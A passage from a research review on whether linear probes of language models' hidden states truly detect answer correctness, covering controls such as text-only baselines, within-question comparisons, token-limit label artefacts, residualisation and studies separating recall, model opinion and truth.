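| Logic, second set, a sister model | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |

Each "all pairs" test scored every answer with a probe that had not been trained on its question. The intervals in the last two rows include chance, so the positive result comes from only one model and one kind of puzzle. These two rows don't show that the signal is absent, however.

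Kirin also found that the conclusion came earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one in 78% of the 237 pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Its success therefore depends on how soon the model will state its conclusion, which would fit a model that rushes to wrong conclusions. Timing alone ranks 78% of all pairs correctly, more than the probe does, but it isn't known until the model has answered.

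The first 48 tokens of text reveal as much about which answer is right as the hidden states do. A classifier using only word weights ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly and 76% of all 237. A larger language model, fine-tuned on the same tokens, ranked 72% of the 73 correctly. On the first set of questions, the probe did better than the fine-tuned models when Kirin scored all the pairs, but on the held-out pairs it didn't clearly beat the stronger of them.

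Comparing answers to the same question does not remove shortcuts in the answers themselves. Two answers can differ in length, pace and phrasing, and a probe that detects any of these can score well on the comparison. Like an ordinary AUROC, a within-question result therefore needs a text-only baseline given the same tokens.

### When "wrong" means "ran out of tokens"

A limit on answer length can create a shortcut of this kind. Unfinished attempts count as wrong, so the slower of two attempts at the same problem can fail because it reaches the limit. A probe that detects a slow start would then rank the pair correctly without any information about the quality of the reasoning.

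Kirin's early labels for school mathematics, described earlier, had this fault. The original test had enough answers labelled wrong largely because many of them weren't errors. After Kirin doubled the limit and corrected the labels, the held-out data had only 21 wrong answers, fewer than the minimum of 30 that Kirin had set in advance, so a proper test required 2,000 more problems.

The labels also depend on which stated answer is graded, because Ouro-RLTT often kept writing after it had answered. When Kirin graded the first stated answer instead of the last in the logic data, 77 of 1,745 labels changed.

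*It's the Problem, Not the Path* shows that a token limit can create apparent breakthroughs in a model's reasoning. Researchers look for breakthroughs by cutting a chain of reasoning at various points, letting the model continue several times from each, and noting the first point from which most continuations succeed. The paper applies this method to two small models on 89 problems, with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each continuation, and adds a control in which the model starts from scratch with the same total number of tokens. With this control, only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem still counted as a breakthrough. The other apparent breakthroughs usually marked the point at which the rest of the solution fitted into the limit.

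On problems it could not solve almost at once, Ministral-3 3B solved none from scratch with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10–12%. With a tight limit, a correctness label would therefore mostly reflect which problems need long solutions for Ministral, but which problems the model can't do for Gemma.

In all nine cases where the total budgets matched exactly, continuing from the model's own reasoning succeeded more often than starting again. But in 11 of 13 cases, a fresh start with more tokens also reached the success threshold, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens.

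To avoid these labels, researchers can raise the limit until the success rate stops rising and count unfinished attempts separately from wrong ones. Removing unfinished attempts also filters the data, so researchers should report how many there were. In Kirin's second logic set, about 30% of the answers had no usable conclusion.

### Training the probe to compare answers

A probe trained on one answer per question may be poor at comparing answers to the same question, even if the hidden states contain the information it needs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) explains why by sorting training examples into four kinds, according to whether the model knows the answer to the question and whether the answer given is right. A model usually answers correctly when it knows the answer and wrongly when it doesn't, so if researchers just collect and mark its answers, nearly all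 the examples are right answers to questions it knows or wrong answers to questions it doesn't. A probe can separate these two kinds by detecting whether the model knows the answer, but this can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question because it is the same for all of them.

Gekhman and colleagues' remedy is to train the probe only on questions the model probably knows the answer to. For each of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, they kept a question if the model's most probable answer was right, and used that answer as the positive example. They then sampled more answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until they got a wrong one to use as the negative example. Both answers come from the model because it often assigns low probability to invented wrong answers, and a probe trained on those could learn to detect improbability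 instead of error. They did not test whether training in the usual way would have been worse, so the argument for their method is plausible but unproven.

One study tested probes on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author, each with a single answer that is hard to guess. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. It defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that are ranked correctly, which is the within-question AUROC except for how ties are handled. It compared the probe with three scores computed from the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The probe ranked more pairs correctly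 than any of the three for every model and every type of question. Its score was on average 40% higher than the best of them, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones.

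For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models can encode facts they almost never generate. The probability the model assigned to these reference answers doesn't explain the ranking, since it was extremely low.

Another possible shortcut is that a probe could learn what a cleanly written name looks like. Positive examples were kept only if they matched the reference answer exactly, while the negatives came from high-temperature sampling. The added reference answers are also cleanly written. A text-only reader trained on the same pairs would show whether this matters, but the comparison covers only scores from the model itself. Without such a reader, or a probe on another model, the result shows that hidden states contain more information than the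 output probabilities, but not that they contain more information about the answers than another reader would have.

### Choosing among sampled answers

A probe that can rank answers to the same question can also pick the best of several. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* describes a test in which Mistral-7B-Instruct answered each question 30 times and a probe, reading the tokens that state the answer, chose the answer it scored highest. The researchers compared this with choosing the most probable answer, the most frequent answer or a random one, on trivia, mathematics and pronoun questions. The probe improved accuracy on all three types of question.

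The improvement depended on how the 30 answers were distributed. On trivia, it was minimal when the model was usually right. It reached 30 to 40 points in some cases, such as when the model repeated one wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once, or when a right and a wrong answer were about equally common. The researchers also report large gains on questions that drew more than ten different answers. The paper attributes these gains to questions with no right answer among the 30, which must be a mistake, since choosing among wrong answers could not help. The researchers conclude that a model may hold information about which answer is right and still state a wrong one.

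None of the three comparisons uses the answers' text, and Kirin's results show why that matters. Ouro-RLTT wrote four answers to each logic question, and for 39 held-out questions, some of the answers were right and others wrong. A probe picked a right answer 34 times, while a random choice would succeed 23 times on average. A selector without access to hidden states succeeded 35 times, using the answer's length, whether it had a line for the final answer, and whether it had reached the token limit. In most of the 39 groups, the selector could do well by avoiding an answer with no readable conclusion. When Kirin made sure every answer had a readable conclusion, the probe succeeded on 27 of 32 questions and the selector on 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

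The table gives an idea of the practical value for factual questions. It shows the share answered correctly in Gekhman and colleagues' study, averaged over their three models.

| Way of choosing the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always taking the most probable next token | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 sampled answers | 22.0% |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
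| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added to the list | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

The probe ranks pairs much better than the output probabilities do, but choosing answers with it adds only 1.4 points over choosing the most probable answer. A right answer that ranks above many wrong ones raises the pairwise score, even if another wrong answer ranks first and is chosen.

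### Programs that differ only in the fault

Attempts at the same question still differ in style, so one can instead compare answers that are identical except for the mistake. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) did this with programs in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They took correct solutions from two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench, and applied 20 rules that each introduce one small fault, such as changing a plus to a minus or deleting a statement. They kept the faulty versions that failed the task's tests, 4,566 for HumanEval and 27,928 for BigCodeBench.

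They computed the fault-only direction from the hidden states of the pairs by the difference-of-averages method, using four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared it with a direction fitted to ordinary pairs, each pairing the benchmark's own solution with a language model's failed attempt. They then used each direction to pick the right program from four candidates, where guessing gives 25%. The last column shows how well the fault-only direction separated new pairs of the kind it was fitted to.

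| Benchmark | Ordinary pairs, one of four | Fault-only pairs, one of four | Fault-only pairs, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 56.7% | 19.6% | 83.3% |
| HumanEval | 52.8% | 47.6% | 71.6% |

The fault-only direction works on fault-only pairs, but on BigCodeBench it does worse than guessing at the task that matters. The choice of layer is part of the problem, since choosing it on BigCodeBench's candidates instead of the fault-only pairs raises the score from 19.6% to 32.9%. Even with the best layer for each direction, the fault-only direction scores 36.8% and the other direction 61.6%. Adding rewritten versions of the faulty programs, with the same fault but different names and structure, changed almost nothing.

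Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a slightly damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging independent attempts. The ordinary direction's advantage may also come from coding style, since its right programs came from the benchmark and its wrong ones from a language model. If the right candidate in the four-way test is also the benchmark's solution, the same difference in style would help there. Fitting the ordinary direction to right and wrong attempts by the same model would distinguish between the two explanations.

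### Stratifying, matching and residualisation

Often there is only one stored answer per question, or the probe reads only the question. Researchers then use weaker controls that hold some features of the question equal. They can stratify by topic or answer type, as in the earlier comparisons, or regress those features out of the hidden state or the score. They can also match each right answer with a wrong answer to a different question of similar type, topic and difficulty.

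Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried two of these in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, but their probe predicts the kind of reasoning a question needs, not whether the answer is right. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation). A linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark, so the probe could have been detecting the benchmark instead.

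Researchers first stratified by the number of answer options, keeping only the two benchmarks with four options per question. The probe's accuracy was still nearly perfect, because the benchmarks also differ in subject and vocabulary. Stratifying and matching equalise only the features that researchers have thought of and recorded. Using more features makes the groups smaller, until few contain both a right and a wrong answer.

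Sahoo and colleagues then used residualisation, fitting a regression that predicts the hidden state from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the response, subtracting the prediction, and training the probe on what was left. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

The fall to chance was almost guaranteed, so the data don't support so strong a conclusion. A regression on the benchmark's name subtracts each benchmark's average hidden state, which leaves all three with an average of about zero. A linear classifier fitted to groups with the same average has nothing to separate them by. Since benchmark and reasoning type coincide exactly, the regression would have removed a real representation of deduction along with the formatting. The experiment shows that the probe's 100% accuracy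 is not evidence that the model represents reasoning types, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such representations.

Residualising on the benchmark is safer for a correctness probe, provided each benchmark contains both right and wrong answers. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 73.2% of questions in LogiQA, 93.6% in ARC-Challenge and 91.2% in αNLI. A probe that detected only which benchmark a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.69 on this mixture. Residualising subtracts each benchmark's average hidden state, which removes that cue and keeps the differences between right and wrong answers within each benchmark. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* applies the same method to individual problems, subtracting each problem's average.

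Features such as popularity are harder to handle because they are correlated with what the model knows, so regressing them out also removes part of the signal about that knowledge.

Residualisation can also remove too little, because a linear regression finds only straight-line relationships. Suppose one number in the hidden state is high for very short and very long questions and low for those in between. A regression on length finds no slope and leaves that number unchanged, so a probe can still use it to detect unusual lengths. Groups with the same average hidden state can also differ in how widely their hidden states spread, and a classifier with a hidden layer can use that difference.

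Researchers can check for such a remainder by training a classifier with a hidden layer to predict the removed feature from the residuals. If it does better than chance on held-out questions, the removal was incomplete. No similar check shows how much real signal the regression removed, so researchers should report the AUROC before and after it.

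## What may be claimed when a signal survives the controls

Each control rules out one explanation for a probe's score, so a signal that passes it supports some claims about the model and leaves others untested. People use "the model knows when it is wrong" to mean at least five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. Correctness is predictable. The probe has to score above chance on held-out questions with sound labels. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, predicted from the first output token whether six models' answers were right, with about 75% accuracy. On trivia, however, always predicting a right answer was already 73.5% accurate for Gemma 2 9B, and its hidden states reached 78.5%.
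2. Correctness is predictable beyond the text. The probe has to beat a strong predictor that sees the same question and answer as text. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, report that a detector using internal signals beat every text classifier they trained, on every dataset.
3. The signal is private to this model. The probe has to beat an external probe, in a comparison that doesn't handicap the external one. Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage on facts and none in mathematics, using a test that favours the model's own probe.
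4. The signal tracks whether this answer is right. The probe has to rank right answers above wrong ones to the same question, and do so better than a reader of the same tokens. Gekhman and colleagues' probes beat the model's output probabilities at this, but without a text-only comparison.
5. The model itself uses the signal. Changing the signal has to change what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed how often a model declined to answer by pushing its hidden states along a confidence direction.

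Evidence for a strong claim does not necessarily support the weaker ones. Kirin's probe could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same logic question, but a classifier given only the text did as well. The familiarity features that Ferrando and colleagues found affect refusals, so the model uses them. However, these features respond to a person's name and cannot distinguish a true statement about that person from a false one. Researchers therefore have to state which of the five claims they tested.

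Even a signal that passes the controls for shortcuts may reflect something other than whether the answer is true, such as whether the model is recalling something or whether it would endorse the answer if asked.

### Recall without truth

Cheang and colleagues tested the recall explanation by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name, as described earlier, to divide wrong answers into two kinds. Unassociated errors have little to do with the subject. For example, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Associated errors come from a strong but misleading link between the subject and the wrong answer, such as Obama and Chicago.

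LLaMA-3-8B made 7,381 unassociated and 1,406 associated errors on the 12,293 prompts. The hidden states for associated errors resembled those for right answers. At the subject's name, the two groups had hidden states of about the same size, while those for unassociated errors were about 5% smaller in the middle layers. In later layers, each familiar subject shifted the last token's hidden state in a different direction. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between these last-token states was about 0.2 among right answers and among associated errors. It was about 0.5 among unassociated errors, so they formed a cluster that a probe can find easily.

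The researchers then trained detectors to separate right answers from one kind of error at a time, with 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector | LLaMA, unassociated errors | LLaMA, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
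| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

On unassociated errors, the subject's page views did nearly as well as the probes on LLaMA. On associated errors, page views and the answer's probability performed at chance, and the best probe reached only 0.69.

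The 0.69 is too high to fit the strictest version of Cheang and colleagues' view that hidden states reflect recall and not truthfulness, because something in LLaMA's last-token states separates some associated errors from right answers. Part of the resemblance between associated errors and right answers comes from the method, which sorts errors by how strongly they depend on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the flow of attention. They point out that corrupting the hidden states at the name or at the last token, which was not used in the sorting, also had similar effects on right answers and associated errors.

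A single AUROC can hide this weakness. Over a mixture of errors, the AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the errors. Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's, so a probe that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89.

The probe would be poor at catching the errors people are most likely to believe, but most readers would take its score of 0.89 as evidence that the model can tell when it is wrong. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately.

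Refusal training had the same limit. They trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, slightly below the 29.5% for questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions with such errors.

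### The model's own opinion

A model can often output a judgment of whether an answer is correct, and that judgment is usually accurate. A probe trained on correctness could therefore learn to detect the judgment instead. Lu separated the two using the conflict cases mentioned earlier.

For each question, Lu sampled eight answers from a model and kept the question if at least one answer was right and one was wrong. Lu picked one of each and asked the same model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The pair stayed in the data only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. The questions were 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's resulting answers to the film questions.

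| | The model judges it correct | The model judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A: 927 | B: 1,853 |
| Wrong answer | C: 293 | D: 2,487 |

The model endorsed 33% of its right answers and 11% of its wrong ones. A probe that detected only whether the model endorsed an answer would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.33 − 0.11) / 2, or 0.61, on these answers. It would also pass a within-question comparison, because the model can endorse one answer to a question and not another.

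Comparing groups B and C distinguishes the explanations, because a probe that tracks truth should rank B above C, and one that tracks the model's opinion should do the reverse. Lu fitted the usual difference-of-averages direction to right and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements, and read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its opinion. Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, fitting on mathematics and testing on films, and the other way round. In all eight tests the direction followed opinion, ranking the wrong but endorsed answer higher in 57% to 87% of pairs.

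Lu also split the direction in two. If A, B, C and D stand for the average hidden state of each group, then

opinion direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

truth direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2,

and the two add up to A − D, the contrast between answers on which opinion and fact agree. When Lu moved them to the other subject, the opinion direction predicted the model's judgement of the conflict cases with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The truth direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, worse than guessing in every test.

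In the conflict cases the opinion is always the opposite of the truth, so even a trace of opinion in the truth direction pulls its score below 0.5. The low scores therefore don't mean that the hidden states contain nothing about truth. Because of this, Lu ran a further analysis on all four groups, comparing answers to the same question. Both directions, including the one fitted to track truth, still followed the model's judgement more closely than correctness in every transfer.

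Several controls address other explanations for the gap between the two directions' AUROCs.

- Likelihood and length. Lu regressed out the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and their number. The gap stayed clearly positive in all eight tests, at 0.18 to 0.75.
- Answer letter. Lu applied the directions, without refitting, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, where the answer is a single letter. After an adjustment for which letter it was, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 tests. The exception was −0.03, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.08.
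- The words "Yes" and "No". Lu replaced them with X and Y and averaged over both assignments. All 16 gaps were positive, though four were inconclusive, with as few as 4 or 13 right but rejected answers in the data.
- The question. Lu fitted the directions to differences between two answers to the same question, and all eight gaps remained.

The data cover only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, with a firm judgement both times, so they don't show how often the model's judgement conflicts with the truth in ordinary use. Lu tested simple linear directions, and a richer probe might do better. Within a single subject, the truth direction also beat chance for one model, Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Lu notes that the judgement may reflect familiarity, fluency or a general readiness to endorse answers.

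*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a similar imbalance in a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. The model answered multiple-choice questions and was later shown its answer and asked to either commit to it or say "I don't know". Kumaran trained probes on the hidden state just after the answer, before the second prompt. The probe for the later choice reached an AUROC of about 0.94, while the probe for correctness reached about 0.66, no better than combining the model's answer probabilities with its stated confidence. The two signals lay in almost perpendicular directions.

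A signal can be expected to predict a model's decisions somewhat better than its correctness, because the model determines its own decisions but not the facts, as Kazei argued about refusals. But Kumaran also studied stated confidence in four models that did not reason before answering. The part of stated confidence that answer probabilities did not predict still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). A user who reads "90% confident" as the probability of being right may therefore mostly be learning how likely the model is to stand by its answer.

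### Errors that the model repeats

If probes detected only recall or opinion, they should do badly on errors that a model makes consistently and endorses. Wang (2026) tested probes on such errors in *Confidently Wrong*, using questions that require the model to calculate a figure, such as a percentage change, from an excerpt of a company's financial filing. The questions came from FinQA (about 6,100) and TAT-QA (1,138).

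Three models with eight or nine billion parameters answered each question once, then eight more times with random sampling. Wang called an answer confident if all eight samples agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident FinQA answers were wrong. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden states at two thirds of the network's depth, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Wang compared it with three scores based on token probabilities and with the probability that the model calls its own answer true when asked. The table gives AUROCs on the confident answers.

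| Data and model | Wrong answers | Best single output score | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 1,137 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 861 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 74 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

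On FinQA, the probe's lead is well outside the range of chance for all three models, and the probe also beat a trained combination of the output scores. On TAT-QA, two of the three intervals for its lead include zero.

These results count against both alternative explanations. The model calculates its answers from figures in the prompt, so recalling stored facts plays little part. The probe also predicted correctness better than the model's stated opinion of its own answers did, and when all eight samples give the same answer, the model's commitment varies little.

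But Wang did not run a question-only control or any other text baseline, as Wang acknowledges in the limitations, and several results suggest that such a baseline would do fairly well. On FinQA, the probe applied before the model starts answering has 70% of the full probe's lead over the output scores for Gemma, 74% for Qwen and nearly all of it for Llama. At that point the hidden state may encode how many steps the calculation needs or how cluttered the table is, both of which can be worked out from the text alone.

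Choosing confident answers also puts the output scores at a disadvantage. It removes most of the variation in the model's confidence, which those scores depend on, while the questions still differ as much as ever in type and difficulty. In a pilot experiment on 800 FinQA questions, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it reached an AUROC of 0.625 from surface features of the text. The best output scores on the confident FinQA answers are no higher than that, though the pilot included all answers, not only confident ones.

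The probe's advantage was largest for calculation errors and answers with the wrong sign. The probe might detect that the model has made a mistake, or that the question asks about a kind of change for which sign errors are common. A text classifier trained on the question, the excerpt and the written reasoning, with the same data split, would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone trains one, the study supports the claim that hidden states contain information about errors that the model's output scores lack, but not the stronger claim that this information is also missing from the text.

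### Whether the model acts on the signal

In their steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four answer options and a fifth option to abstain. From questions the model answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the weak group's average hidden state from the strong group's to get a steering direction. On 500 other questions, adding this direction in the middle layers cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

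They had also shown that GPT-4o's confidence predicts whether it abstains far better than the question's difficulty or an embedding of the question's text does. A question shortcut is therefore unlikely to explain when GPT-4o abstains.

The signal was a poor guide to correctness, though. When the model answered 93% of the questions, 53.7% of its answers were right, and when it answered 33.5%, 59.2% were right. If steering changed only which questions the model answered, the model would have correctly answered about 51% of the additional questions it declined ((0.93 × 0.537 − 0.335 × 0.592) / 0.595), so it would have given up about as many right answers as wrong ones.

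How the researchers built the direction also limits what the experiment can prove. The direction contrasts strong with weak preference for answering over abstaining, so it may act directly on that decision and not on a judgement of correctness that feeds into it. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers. But the model abstains when the abstain option has the highest probability, so this measure is close to the outcome it is meant to explain.

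Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They asked models to check an answer and then correct it. The hidden state just after the answer predicted whether the model would detect an error, and did so better than the model's stated confidence. It also predicted which errors the model could correct, which no behavioural measure did. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring this signal restored error detection. A signal that tracked only the model's commitment to its answer would not be expected to separate errors the model can fix from errors it can't.

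A model might also use a correctness signal while working out its answer, but the results are mostly negative. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) used an arithmetic task in which the model searches for a solution and can backtrack. Correctness was linearly decodable, but steering along the direction gave no consistent improvement, and a direction that captured correctness in one respect could fail in another. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that steering also failed on medical questions, although erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the model's computation did depend on it. A model could still use a correctness signal to decide whether to answer, even if changing that signal doesn't improve its answers.

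### Useful predictors that are not evidence of self-knowledge

A probe can help someone decide which answers to check even if these questions remain unsettled. Wang simulated a reviewer with time to check 20% of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers. Checking the answers that the probe rated worst would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 37% using the model's assessment of its own answers and 20% choosing at random. The reviewer would still catch 45% even if the probe only recognised hard questions. The savings that Lugoloobi and colleagues obtained by routing questions between models would also remain.

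A shortcut is acceptable in this role as long as the link between the feature and the model's errors is stable. In the earlier 200-question example, passing the 100 open questions to a person catches 70 of the 90 errors. If an update then raises the model's success on open questions from 30% to 80%, the same as on yes/no questions, the rule catches 20 of 40 errors, no better than picking 100 questions at random. If instead the model stays the same but open questions grow from half of the traffic to 90%, the rule sends 180 of every 200 questions to a person and doesn't help choose among them.

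Abstention is harder to justify than routing because a system that declines every question on a topic where it is weak also withholds correct answers from the people asking. This may be reasonable for dosage questions, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but irritating in a trivia app.

Liu and colleagues trained text classifiers on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to questions that require combining several facts, then tested whether the text shortcuts carried over to simpler questions from other datasets. The classifiers ranged from word weights to a fine-tuned encoder with 110 million parameters. On the kind of questions used in training, with supporting passages in the prompt, the classifiers came within a few points of the internal detector's AUROC of 0.93. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the fine-tuned encoder's AUROC fell to just over 0.60, below the simpler classifiers, while the internal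 detector scored 0.90 and 0.93. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to links between an answer's form and its correctness that hold in only one dataset.

That is a good reason to prefer internal signals when the traffic may change, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer. Wang's probes lost 0.07 to 0.16 of AUROC between the two financial datasets and usually ended up below the output scores, which need no training. Even Liu and colleagues' detector did worse on TriviaQA without passages (0.87) than methods that sample ten extra answers and measure their agreement (up to 0.92).

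Before relying on a probe, operators can hold out a whole topic, format or time period and measure how far the AUROC falls. Once the probe is running, they should track the mix of question types and repeat the test after every model update. They should also grade a small random sample of answers, including ones the probe rated safe, because reviewers who see only flagged answers will never find the errors the probe has started to miss.
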